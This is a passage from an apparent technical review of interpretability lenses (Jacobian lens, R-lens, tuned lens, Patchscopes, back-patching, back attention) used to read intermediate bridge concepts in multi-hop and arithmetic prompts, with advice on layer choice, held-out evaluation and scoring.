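The main choice is where to measure z. Their default for Sonnet 4.5 is the output of the penultimate layer rather than the last. They found that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, and they suggest that this layer specialises in calibrating the next-token prediction and holds less meaning. After J_ℓ, the lens still applies the final normalisation and the unembedding, so a lens that targets the penultimate layer treats the last layer as the identity. This is the logit lens's assumption, but applied only to the last layer, where it does the least harm.

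A second choice is which effects of h to count. A change in h can alter both the information the model moves between positions and which positions later layers attend to. One variant blocks the second effect by holding the attention patterns fixed. Other variants count only effects on the current position, which brings the lens closer to the logit lens, or only effects on later positions, which isolates what h makes available to the rest of the text.

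Gurnee and colleagues found that these choices made little difference overall. Using the mean with the penultimate layer was slightly better for finding intermediate concepts, and holding the attention patterns fixed could increase the effect of intervening on the lens's directions.

The choice of token positions can matter more in some models than in others. The first few positions of a text often have unusually large vectors, which can dominate an average. In *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the lens's median rank at early layers from 8,320 to 408. Gurnee and colleagues tried a similar exclusion on Sonnet 4.5 and saw no meaningful improvement.

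Fitting takes one backward pass through the model for each coordinate of z on each prompt. Each pass yields one row of every layer's matrix. For a model with 1,600 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, that makes 1.6 million backward passes, though many can run together in batches. Most of these passes are unnecessary. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, a lens fitted on 10 prompts already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and further prompts brought only modest gains. *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial, reports that fitting a lens on 100 prompts for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, took about 11 hours on a laptop. A Hugging Face folder called *jacobian lens* offers ready-made lenses for a number of open models. Once a lens is fitted, each readout takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens.

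Mistakes in fitting a lens are easy to make and hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four wrong attempts, all of which produced plausible numbers. One error was to use the vector that enters a layer, when the reference code uses the one that leaves it. The resulting matrix had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the published one, so the difference could be mistaken for noise. Another error was to include the last position of each sequence, which pulls the average towards the identity because that position has no later ones to affect. Only a comparison with a published lens revealed these errors.

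The formula averages over later positions, while Gurnee and colleagues' pseudocode sums over them. If every pair of positions counts equally, the two results differ only by a constant factor, about 64 for sequences of 128 tokens. The final normalisation divides by the size of the vector, which cancels this factor and leaves the readout unchanged.

### Correcting the backward pass

The Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in early layers, roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Either those layers hold nothing that the model could put into words, or the averaged derivative becomes too inaccurate over so many layers.

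Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, tested the second explanation. They fit their lens in the same way but changed how the backward pass treats three operations. The modified backward pass treats the divisor in each normalisation and the nonlinear factor in each MLP's activation function as constants. Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it splits the credit evenly between them to avoid counting it twice. The model's forward computation stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible.

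The R-lens often found concepts at earlier layers than the Jacobian lens did. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it found "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens found it only at layer 14. The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in the early layers. It had no advantage in the smallest models that Blank and colleagues tested, but it did better in the others, and the gap grew with model size. The gap was widest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion for each token.

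These results are evidence that early layers hold readable concepts, but weaker evidence that the model resolves the bridge so early. "Sushi" and "Japan" are closely associated, so a vector at layer 2 may point towards "Japan" for almost any sentence about sushi. Blank and colleagues also scored the lenses by averaging over layers, which rewards finding a concept early. They note that the Jacobian lens usually finds the same concept in a later layer, so the R-lens is mainly useful for following a computation from layer to layer. It is less useful for detecting whether a bridge is present at all, except for some concepts that appear only in early layers. On the token "Verona", for example, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th place.

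### The comparison on six kinds of prompt

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they knew in advance which intermediate concept the model should compute. The concept was always a single-token word that differed from the predicted output and did not appear in the input. They looked for it at one chosen token position per prompt.

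The table gives an example of each kind. The arithmetic example is invented, and the others come from Blank and colleagues, who built similar sets.

| Prompt set | Example | Concept to find | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | The colour of the planet fourth from the Sun | Mars | Modest |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up their phones when a woman goes shopping | fame | Modest |
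| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small | Substantial |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | Substantial |
| Typo | A sentence containing "resturant" | restaurant | Substantial |

A concept counts as recovered at k if it is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against the logarithm of k and measure the area under the curve, rather than choosing one value of k. They scale the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. For example, if k runs from 1 to 100, a lens whose best rank for every concept is 10 scores 0.5, because 10 is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic axis.

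The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, and the tuned lens scored lowest of the three. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In these two sets, the next token at the position examined is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token gives no relevant information.

The multi-hop result matters most for bridge concepts, and there the Jacobian lens had only a modest lead over the logit lens. This is probably partly because the scoring requires a concept to appear at only one layer, so the logit lens isn't penalized for missing "Mars" in the early layers if "Mars" shows up later. The Jacobian lens may therefore add little when the question is whether the bridge appears at all, but it is more useful for finding when the bridge appears. The multi-hop set also has only 50 bridge concepts, so each one accounts for two percentage points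 of pass@k, and a few questions could explain much of the lead.

All of this evidence comes from the people who invented the Jacobian lens. They chose the prompts, positions and measure, and they used the same measure to compare recipes for their own lens, whereas the logit lens has no settings to compare. Comparing recipes probably didn't decide the result, because the recipes differed little. Outside attempts have had mixed results. In the tutorial on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets, scoring 0.53 against 0.26 on multi-hop questions. In the attempt on GPT-2, its ranks were roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens's.

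Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on each lens's directions and found that the Jacobian lens's directions had the largest effects on the model's answers. This matters for a study that goes on to swap or remove a concept, because it needs a direction that affects the model's answers as well as a word that ranks high.

### Why the tuned lens skips to the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which explains much of why it misses bridge concepts. At the end of the spider question, the model gives "8" a high probability and "spider" a low one. A middle-layer readout that ranked "spider" first would have a large KL divergence from this prediction, so training discourages it. As the lens fits its target better, it replaces the bridge with the answer more thoroughly.

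A second problem would remain even with a different target. A lens trained to predict outputs learns to use any feature of h that helps, including features that don't cause the output. Suppose that later layers fetch "eight" from another position in the text, and that in the training passages this happens exactly when the vector at the current position contains "spider". Let a be the amount of "spider" in the vector, and suppose that a and the final score of "eight" are both 1 in half of the passages and both 0 in the other half. A regression of the score on a has a slope of 1, so a regression-based lens turns "spider" into "eight". The derivative of the score with respect to a is 0, because changing a while leaving the other position alone doesn't change what the later layers fetch.

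Real vectors contain many clues of this kind. A middle layer may already encode that the answer will be a colour or a number, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens infers the type of token from such signals and then outputs the most likely token of that type. In the earliest layers, the lens's matrix A_ℓ is practically the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector b_ℓ, the readouts became almost the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens's better predictions at these layers thus come from b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt.

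A derivative can still skip ahead to the answer. If the model uses "spider" to find "eight", then strengthening "spider" makes "eight" more likely on that prompt, and the derivative includes this effect. The Jacobian lens avoids the answer because it averages over text in which spiders rarely lead to the number of their legs. It is probably less reliable for pairs that belong together in most texts, such as a country and its capital, because averaging can't separate two words if one nearly always makes the other more likely.

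Another lens from the same paper, the template lens, supports this explanation. It assigns directions to whole words, even those that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude writes short passages that the word would naturally complete, and the researchers average the model's vectors at the end of those passages. They then subtract the average for all other words and correct for how the coordinates vary together. The resulting direction separates contexts where the model is about to say the word from contexts where it is not.

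Like the tuned lens, the template lens is fitted to what accompanies an output, not to what causes it, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it skipped to the answer prematurely in some early layers. But it works clearly better for longer words. On a question whose bridge is "photosynthesis", the template lens ranked the full word near the top, while the Jacobian lens could produce only the fragment "phot". To use the template lens, the researcher has to choose a vocabulary in advance and run the model a few hundred times for every word in it.

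### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, which dates from 2024, involves no fitted map. It copies the vector from layer ℓ and position t of the question into layer ℓ′ and position t′ of a run on a second prompt:

h′_(ℓ′, t′) ← h_(ℓ, t)

The model then generates text as usual. In the Mistral 7B experiment on SOCRATES questions, t′ was the position of the placeholder "x". The general method can also transform the vector before inserting it and use a different model for the second run.

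The logit lens is the special case where the vector goes in after the last layer. The earlier it goes in, the more layers process it before the model outputs any words.

Those extra layers are the reason to use the method. They may be able to decode a format that a single matrix cannot translate, and they can produce a name of any length, such as "Stevie Wonder" where a lens gives only "Stevie".

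The extra layers can also do part of the reasoning themselves. Suppose a researcher takes a vector from an early layer at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", before the model has recalled who that is. The vector may encode only that the phrase is about the singer of a particular song. In the second run, the later layers could look up the singer, and the text would name Stevie Wonder. A hit therefore shows that the vector holds enough information for the model to work out the bridge, but in the first run the model may not have worked it out by that layer, or at any later one.

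If the second Patchscopes run can supply the bridge concept itself, the true rate could be lower than the one Yang, Kassner and colleagues measured on Mistral 7B, so their measurement is not strictly a lower bound.

It would help to insert the vector no earlier than the layer it came from, so that it goes through no more layers than it would have in the original run. It would also help to run a control with a vector from a prompt that mentions the song but doesn't ask about its singer. If the second run also outputs "Stevie Wonder" from that vector, the association with the song is enough to produce the hit.

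Patchscopes is also slower than a lens. A 12-token question in a 32-layer model has 384 vectors, and each needs its own run and at least one generated text, which somebody then has to check for the bridge. Patchscopes is therefore more practical for checking a lens's results at a few positions than for searching a whole prompt. Researchers also use it to study fine-tuning, by inserting the difference between a model's vectors before and after fine-tuning.

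A later method, the natural-language autoencoder, trains one model to describe a vector in words and a second to reconstruct the vector from the description. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training the two models together increases the risk of invented content, because the second model can learn to use details in the description that have no basis in the vector.

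## Choosing the token and layer to read

A lens gives a separate readout for every layer at every token position, and the bridge concept may rank first in a few readouts and be missing from the rest. Where a researcher looks therefore affects whether they find the bridge and what they can conclude from finding it.

### What each position can hold

In these models, the vector at a position depends only on the words up to that point. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the descriptive mention of John Lennon ends at "Imagine", the first position where the text so far identifies him. If a readout there contains "Lennon", the model may have resolved the phrase, or it may merely associate the song with its singer. Because "the spouse of" comes earlier, the model could also start on the second hop at this position.

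The model produces its answer at the last token, "is". That word has nothing to do with music, so any information about Lennon there must have come from earlier positions. Finding Lennon at this token is better evidence that the bridge is available where the model produces its answer. But it could also mean that "John Lennon" is a candidate output, since the model would wrongly give that answer if it stopped after one hop.

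Word order changes what each position can hold. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, study questions such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". At "Mozart's", the model has not yet read "mother", so the vector would be the same if the next word were "father". Mozart's mother, Maria, can be present there only as one of many facts about him. The model can first single her out at "mother", before it has read "spouse". A researcher who always reads the last token of the subject's name would find the bridge at "Imagine" but would look too early in the Mozart question.

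Reading every position avoids having to guess where the bridge is, and it can find a bridge at an unexpected token, such as a punctuation mark or filler token. But a hit then shows only that the bridge is readable somewhere, and a chance match becomes more likely as the researcher searches more readouts. Gurnee and colleagues compromised when they compared lenses, choosing one position per prompt and accepting a hit at any layer.

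### The evidence that models resolve the hops in sequence

The idea that early layers find the bridge and later layers use it comes largely from Biran and colleagues. They read six open models at the end of the descriptive mention and at the last token, using the filtered Wikidata questions described earlier. The models answered some correctly and others incorrectly, even though they could state each fact separately.

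The researchers used Patchscopes instead of a lens. They took the vector from each layer, inserted it into every layer of a second run, and sampled three continuations for each insertion. If any continuation named the entity, they counted the entity as readable at the layer the vector came from. In a 32-layer model, each vector thus had 96 chances to produce the entity's name.

The table gives the share of questions where Patchscopes found the entity at any layer, with the average layer of the first hit in brackets.

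| Model (number of layers) | Model's answer | Bridge at end of mention | Bridge at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | Right | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| | Wrong | 41% (9.1) | 36% (16.4) | 47% (17.5) |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | Right | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| | Wrong | 48% (7.4) | 37% (17.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | Right | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
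| | Wrong | 46% (11.9) | 25% (15.3) | 40% (17.2) |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | Right | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| | Wrong | 57% (29.2) | 46% (34.5) | 50% (35.9) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Right | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| | Wrong | 78% (4.9) | 67% (9.2) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | Right | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |
| | Wrong | 61% (6.3) | 42% (12.9) | 52% (17.2) |

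When the models answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at "Imagine" between 14% and 34% of the way through the network, on average. The answer first became readable at "is" between about 38% and 51% of the way through. Biran and colleagues conclude that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers carry the result to the last token, and later layers resolve the second hop.

They checked the middle step in three ways. They blocked the last token from attending to the end of the mention over windows of seven layers, looked for the bridge in each layer's updates at the last token, and ran Patchscopes on that token. At least one of these methods detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its answer was right. Requiring only one positive result inflates these percentages, but information about the first hop clearly reaches the last token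 in most cases.

The evidence for a strict sequence is weaker because it depends on comparing the bridge at one position with the answer at another. At the last token alone, the answer became readable earlier than the bridge, on average, in three of the six models. This doesn't refute the sequence, because the model could use information from "Imagine" at the last token without Lennon's name ever being readable there. The averages for the bridge and the answer also cover different sets of questions, since each includes only the questions where Patchscopes found that entity.

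Patchscopes may also detect the bridge at too early a layer, because the model can look up the singer during the second run. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes could almost never decode the bridge from later-layer vectors unless they were inserted after the final layer, which is roughly equivalent to using the logit lens. So for the same question and position, Patchscopes can find the bridge in early layers while the logit lens finds it only in later ones.

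### What differs when the model gets the answer wrong

The bridge is often readable even when the model answers wrong. At the end of the mention, Patchscopes recovered it in 41% to 78% of the questions that the models got wrong, close to the 46% to 75% for those they got right. The answer itself was readable much less often in the wrong cases (33% to 65%) than in the right ones (71% to 86%). Most of these errors therefore don't look like failures to identify the bridge.

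Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge often appears too late in the model. If the facts needed for the second hop are stored mainly in earlier layers, a bridge that appears after those layers is of little use. The readouts give this explanation only limited support, because the bridge appeared later in incorrectly answered cases in four of the six models but earlier in the other two. The difference reached three layers only in LLaMA 3 8B.

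They also report that information tends to leave the end of the mention earlier when the model answers incorrectly, perhaps before the model has finished resolving the bridge. But their knockout test used a looser criterion for wrong answers, where any change in the text counted, than for right answers, which the block had to make wrong. That difference alone could produce earlier detections.

### Back-patching and the 66% figure

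Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to test the "too late" explanation more directly. They record the vector at a later layer, run the same question again, and insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, then let the model continue as usual. If the bridge first appeared too late, the inserted vector now carries it through the earlier layers, where the required fact may be stored.

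Back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the cases that the models had originally got wrong. The 66% figure, which the abstract reports as "up to 66%", comes from one model and one position, Pythia 6.9B at the end of the mention. It is the share of 202 wrongly answered questions for which **at least one** pair of source and target layers produced the right answer.

A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and a different one can work for each question. The researchers find the one that works by checking the output against the known answer. A user who doesn't know the answer couldn't do this, so back-patching wouldn't give them 66% accuracy. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical method for answering questions.

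Allowing so many attempts can raise the success rate a lot. Suppose each combination had a 0.2% chance of producing the right answer by accident. If the 496 attempts per question were independent, about 63% of questions would have at least one success, since 1 − 0.998^496 ≈ 0.63. Real attempts are far from independent because neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so this doesn't estimate how many successes were accidental. Inserting vectors from unrelated questions would give a better estimate.

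The paper also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but under the same rule, which counts a question if any combination leaves its answer correct. A single fixed combination might make many of those answers wrong.

The pattern of successes gives some evidence about where the model fails. In all four LLaMA models, back-patching the last token worked slightly more often than back-patching the end of the mention. In LLaMA 2 13B, the successful patches at the last token mostly moved vectors from upper layers to lower ones. This is consistent with the model needing more layers for its second hop, but also with it simply benefiting from more computation.

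### When the answer is readable before the bridge

Two-hop questions are a weak test of whether a model resolves hops in order because they have only one bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion*, published in January 2026, used the same Patchscopes prompt on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with chains of up to four facts. It included questions only if the model answered the full question and each individual fact correctly. The table compares the average layers at which the first bridge became readable at the end of the subject and the final answer became readable at the last token.

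| Facts in chain | GPT-J, first bridge | GPT-J, answer | Llama 3, first bridge | Llama 3, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge, on average, only on four-hop questions in Llama 3. At the last token of these questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, followed by the third bridge at 6.1, the second at 13.2 and the first at 19.4. If the model worked through the chain at that position, the entities should appear in the opposite order.

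Individual questions vary a lot around the averages. In Llama 3, among questions where both entities were readable, the answer came strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. The paper's main text reports no inversion on two-hop questions, but this is true only of the averages.

The lower percentages don't mean much on their own. If the first readable layers of the two entities were random draws from the same distribution, the answer would come first in slightly under half of cases. Such random draws would not explain the four-hop figure, which has a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 77%.

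One possible explanation is noise that favours answers over bridges. The researchers warn that vectors from early layers can make Patchscopes produce random text, which often mentions common entities such as countries and cities. If the final answers are common names more often than the first bridges are, this noise would make the answers seem to appear earlier. They tried to reduce it by keeping only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. The four-hop inversion in Llama 3 remained, but the average gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the filter.

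In the study's explanation, the MLPs in early layers recall many possibly relevant facts and attention in later layers selects among them, so the model doesn't follow a single chain. Recall happens across layers at one position and also across tokens, because the context accumulated by the end of a question can trigger recall of the answer before the model has identified every bridge. The paper compares this early recall to intuition, which can influence the final choice without being part of the step-by-step reasoning.

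To test whether early recall matters, the researchers added noise to the subject's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. They took a vector from this corrupted run, inserted it at one layer and position of a normal run, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early layers at the last few tokens mattered more than the subject's position, especially on longer chains. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject.

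This result does not fit the readouts well, because Llama 3 is the model whose answers appeared before the first bridge on four-hop questions. Llama 3 may make little use of these early answers, or the answers may hardly depend on the subject. For example, a question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so the model could guess one from the words around the subject. Adding noise to the subject would not change that guess, so the intervention would not detect it.

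The study also suggests that back-patching, which moves a late vector into an early layer, could work by helping the model recall the answer there directly, rather than by repairing a chain. Back-patching would sometimes work under either explanation, so its success doesn't show which is correct.

### Why the earliest readable layer does not establish order

If a lens produces no false hits, the model must have computed the bridge or the answer by the layer where the lens first detects it. The model could have computed it much earlier, though, since the concept may at first be in a format that the lens can't read. Detecting the bridge at an earlier layer than the answer therefore doesn't show that the model computed the bridge first. For example, the model could compute the answer at layer 5 and the bridge at layer 8, while the lens detects the bridge at layer 10 and the answer at layer 20.

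If the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the bridge, that doesn't prove the model skipped the bridge either. With Patchscopes, the bridge may even become readable before the original run has formed it, because the second run can supply the entity.

Different lenses can also produce different sequences of top-ranked tokens from the same vectors. On the Mars question, the Jacobian lens's top token was "Mars" and later "red", while the tuned lens went straight to "red". A researcher who had used only the tuned lens might have concluded that the model answered without using the concept of Mars.

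Changing the model's vectors layer by layer gives better evidence of the order in which it uses the bridge and the answer. If replacing the bridge changes the answer only up to a certain layer, the model has probably finished using the bridge by that layer. In Gurnee and colleagues' two-hop experiments, swapping the bridge took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

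### Where recall fails in possessive questions

A strongly readable bridge can contribute to errors, because the model may give the bridge itself as the answer. Yu and colleagues examined 568 questions like the one about Mozart's mother's spouse, in which all three entities are people. LLaMA 2 7B favoured the right answer in 52.3% of them. In 42.4%, which make up most of its errors, it completed the first hop and favoured the resulting bridge. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation and favoured the subject's own spouse or other relative the question asked for.

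To locate the failure, Yu and colleagues developed a method called logit flow. It divides each layer's update into contributions from individual neurons and measures how much each contribution v raises the log probability of the model's output s:

importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer, and the probabilities come from applying the unembedding. Early neurons may contribute only by activating later ones, so the method also measures how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons. Summing these scores by layer and position shows where the information behind an output comes from.

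The researchers found four main stages in how LLaMA 2 7B completes a single fact, such as "Mozart's mother is". At the subject, MLP neurons build up features of Mozart, and attention neurons then extract them, mostly in layers 7 to 20. At "mother" and at the last token, MLP neurons combine these features with the relation, and attention and MLP neurons then extract "Maria", mostly in layers 20 to 31.

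When the model wrongly gave the bridge as its answer to a two-hop question, it relied more heavily on the word "mother" than when it answered correctly. Around layer 28, the last token retrieved information about Maria from the position of that word. That left only layers 28 to 31 to look up her spouse. These layers made "Leopold" more likely, but the retrieved information made "Maria" even more likely.

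This partly supports the idea that the model finds the bridge too late, but that idea leaves out cases where the second hop still runs and its answer loses to the bridge. A late readout at "mother" with "Maria" at the top would count as a successful recovery, even though in these cases that information leads the model to the wrong answer.

The proposed repair, back attention, lets an early layer attend to vectors from later layers of a first pass, including those at other positions. The model then runs again with the result added. For the Mozart question, the trained mechanism mostly took vectors from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and added them at layer 6 of the last token. "Maria" can then pass through almost the whole network again. Yu and colleagues estimate that back attention takes about 1.8 times the usual computation per token.

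They added back attention to five models at layer 6 and trained only the added part. Accuracy on 3,484 of Biran and colleagues' questions rose as follows:

| Model | Before | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

The 66% from back-patching depends on choosing layers separately for each question, but these figures don't. However, they come from comparing models with a trained component to the original models, which had no training on the task, so some of the gain could come from learning the question format or typical answers. Training a component of the same size without access to later layers would show how much the backward connection contributes.

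A smaller experiment comes closer to such a comparison. On addition problems, a one-layer transformer trained from scratch reached 83.8% accuracy, one with back attention reached 93.8%, and a two-layer transformer reached 92.5%. All three had the same training data, so access to later vectors seems to help, at least for addition.

### The layers that hold abstract content in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Users of the Jacobian lens also need to know which layers give meaningful readouts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100 so that layer 38 is 38% of the way through the model. In Sonnet 4.5, they found abstract content between about layers 38 and 92.

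Several measurements change near these boundaries. Before layer 38, the scores in a readout look close to random, and few words stand out. Between the boundaries, the scores concentrate on a few words, and the same word often stays at the top across neighbouring positions, as expected of a concept that matters for a whole passage. After about layer 92, the top words mostly match the model's next token.

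These measurements all use the Jacobian lens, so the lower boundary could be a limit of the lens rather than of the model. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …" that ended in a mixture of two countries' embeddings. They varied the proportions and compared the model's vectors with those for each country alone. In early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement doesn't use a lens, so something in the model does change around that depth.

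Earlier layers can also hold readable concepts. In the same experiment, countries that were not mixed appeared in the Jacobian lens well before layer 38. In all six of Biran and colleagues' models, Patchscopes also detected the bridge before 38% of the depth on average, though the method may explain part of that difference. The range from 38 to 92 is therefore a good default for the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5, but researchers need to measure it again for another model or lens.

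The choice of lens also matters within the range, since the logit lens often misses concepts below about layer 62. Reading a single layer can also miss concepts, because different layers can hold different ones at the same position. When Gurnee and colleagues showed the model lists of unrelated words, about six of the words were present at once across the whole range, but only one or two at layer 79.

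### Following 21, 42 and 49 through the layers

An arithmetic problem makes order easier to study because the steps depend on each other. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The model has to add 4 and 17 to get 21, double it to get 42, and add 7 to get 49. It answered correctly without writing any steps.

In the Jacobian lens at the last token, none of the three numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose in rank together, separating only around layer 71, where 21 ranked first. The number 42 reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers. With a looser criterion, such as being among the top 1,000 tokens, the three might have appeared at almost the same layer, making their order hard to see.

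The researchers then tested whether these were also the layers where each number affects the answer. To replace 21 with another value v, they averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first sum equals v, and again over prompts in which it equals 21. They added the difference to the vector at a single layer L:

h_L ← h_L + (average for v) − (average for 21)

If v is 30, for example, the answer should change from 49 to 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers repeated this for every layer and measured how far the model's scores shifted towards the new answer. They did the same for 42 and 49.

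Replacing 21 changed the answer at around layer 71, but not at much earlier or later layers. Replacing 42 changed it at around layer 79, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers. Replacing a number too early probably fails because the model has not yet computed it at that position, so the two averages hardly differ. Replacing it too late fails because the model has already used it.

This is much stronger evidence of order than the readouts alone, because the replacement doesn't use the lens and measures an effect on the answer. But the task is arithmetic, and the model can't double a sum before it has the sum. With a factual question, the model may associate the subject directly with the answer, so the result doesn't show that models resolve factual questions in the same way.

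A related test on Sonnet 4.5 used coordinate swaps, which exchange the amounts of two concepts' lens directions in a vector. Swapping 21 for 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, while swapping 42 for 63 favoured 70 (63 + 7). The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate result it replaced, so later computation must treat the two results differently.

The lens didn't show every part of the calculation. The number 2 never appeared as a separate concept, but "doubled" did, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests the model adds them in a format the lens can't read. A researcher who searched only for the numbers in the prompt would have missed "doubled" and might have concluded that the model didn't represent the multiplication.

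### Fixing the choice on separate questions

Searching every layer and position is a good way to find where a model represents bridge concepts, but testing on the same questions won't fairly measure how often a lens finds them, because the layer that does best on a set of questions does so partly by luck. The usual remedy is to split the questions into two groups before looking at any readouts, using one to choose the layer and position and the other to measure how often the lens succeeds there.

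1. On the first group, run the lens at every layer and position and record the rank of the bridge. Describe positions by their role, such as "the end of the descriptive mention", because the tenth token means something different in each question.
2. Choose one position and a range of layers, along with the lens and the number of top tokens that will count. A range is usually safer than a single layer, since the bridge may appear at slightly different depths in different questions.
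3. Apply these choices, unchanged, to the second group and report only that result as the recovery rate. The two groups should not share bridge entities, and ideally not templates either. Otherwise the choice may suit John Lennon or one particular wording without working for other questions.
4. Search for control words over the same layers and positions. If the bridge gets 20 layers in which to appear, so should the words it is compared with.

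A hit that appears at several neighbouring layers or positions is more trustworthy than an isolated one. Gurnee and colleagues gave this advice to an AI system that used their lens to audit transcripts. However, hits at neighbouring layers are not independent evidence, because each layer mostly passes on the vector it received.

The same precaution applies to interventions. Yu and colleagues chose layer 6 for back attention based on results from addition problems and then used it for all five models, so they didn't pick the layer to suit the two-hop questions. For back-patching, a researcher could choose one pair of layers using half of the questions the model answered wrongly, then test that pair on the other half. The resulting success rate would describe a fixed procedure, unlike the 66% figure. The researcher should also apply the same patch to questions the model originally answered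 correctly and count how many it then gets wrong.

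## Scoring a match and ruling out chance

A readout ranks the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more, so the bridge concept always appears somewhere in the ranking. To claim that a lens found the bridge, a researcher has to choose a score and show that the bridge scores higher than a concept the model had no reason to represent.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and looks up the rank of "Stevie" at five layers, reading at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". For comparison, the researcher looks up the rank of "Stevie" again with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". The ranks in this table are invented.

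| Layer | Rank of "Stevie", "Superstition" prompt | Rank of "Stevie", "Thriller" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| 14 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 60 | 700 |
| 26 | 8 | 400 |
| 31 | 900 | 850 |

The best rank for "Superstition" is 8, at layer 26. Average ranks are harder to interpret. The mean over the five layers is about 8,800, mostly because of layer 8. The geometric mean, which treats every tenfold change alike, is about 550. Ranks also don't show how probable a token is, since the token in eighth place may have a probability of 5% or 0.01%.

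Top-k presence records only whether the token is among the k highest-ranked tokens. With k = 10, "Stevie" is present at layer 26 and absent at the other four, including layer 20, where it still ranks above 99.9% of the vocabulary. This measure is easy to understand, but the result can depend on the choice of k.

Pass@k, which Gurnee and colleagues used to compare lenses, accepts a hit at any layer, so this question is a full success at k = 10. The metric suits concepts that appear briefly at an unpredictable depth. But the score can only rise as the researcher examines more layers, and a chance hit at one layer counts as much as hits at many. Averaging top-10 presence over the five layers would instead give 0.2, which favours concepts that stay in the residual stream for longer.

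The log probability of the name's first token needs no threshold and is sensitive to small changes. However, softmax makes each token's probability depend on all the others. Suppose a comma has 90% of the probability in one readout and 10% in another, and the remaining tokens keep the same proportions among themselves. Every other token, including "Stevie", then becomes nine times as probable, so its log probability rises by ln 9 ≈ 2.2 while its rank hardly changes.

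Comparing the score with that of a matched prompt removes effects common to both prompts. If the lens ranks "Stevie" too high in every sentence about songs, it also does so for "Thriller". Researchers usually report how often the score is higher on the original prompt. In the example, "Stevie" ranks higher at four of the five layers, but this count treats a move from rank 42,000 to 40,000 the same as a move from 400 to 8. A model could pass this test on every question even if the bridge never ranks near the top of a readout.

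### The entity recall score

Yang and colleagues used a matched-prompt comparison in their 2024 study of LLaMA-2, which set the pattern for later work. Their entity recall score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name, at layer ℓ and at the end of the descriptive mention:

EntRec_ℓ = log softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)), taken at the first token of the bridge

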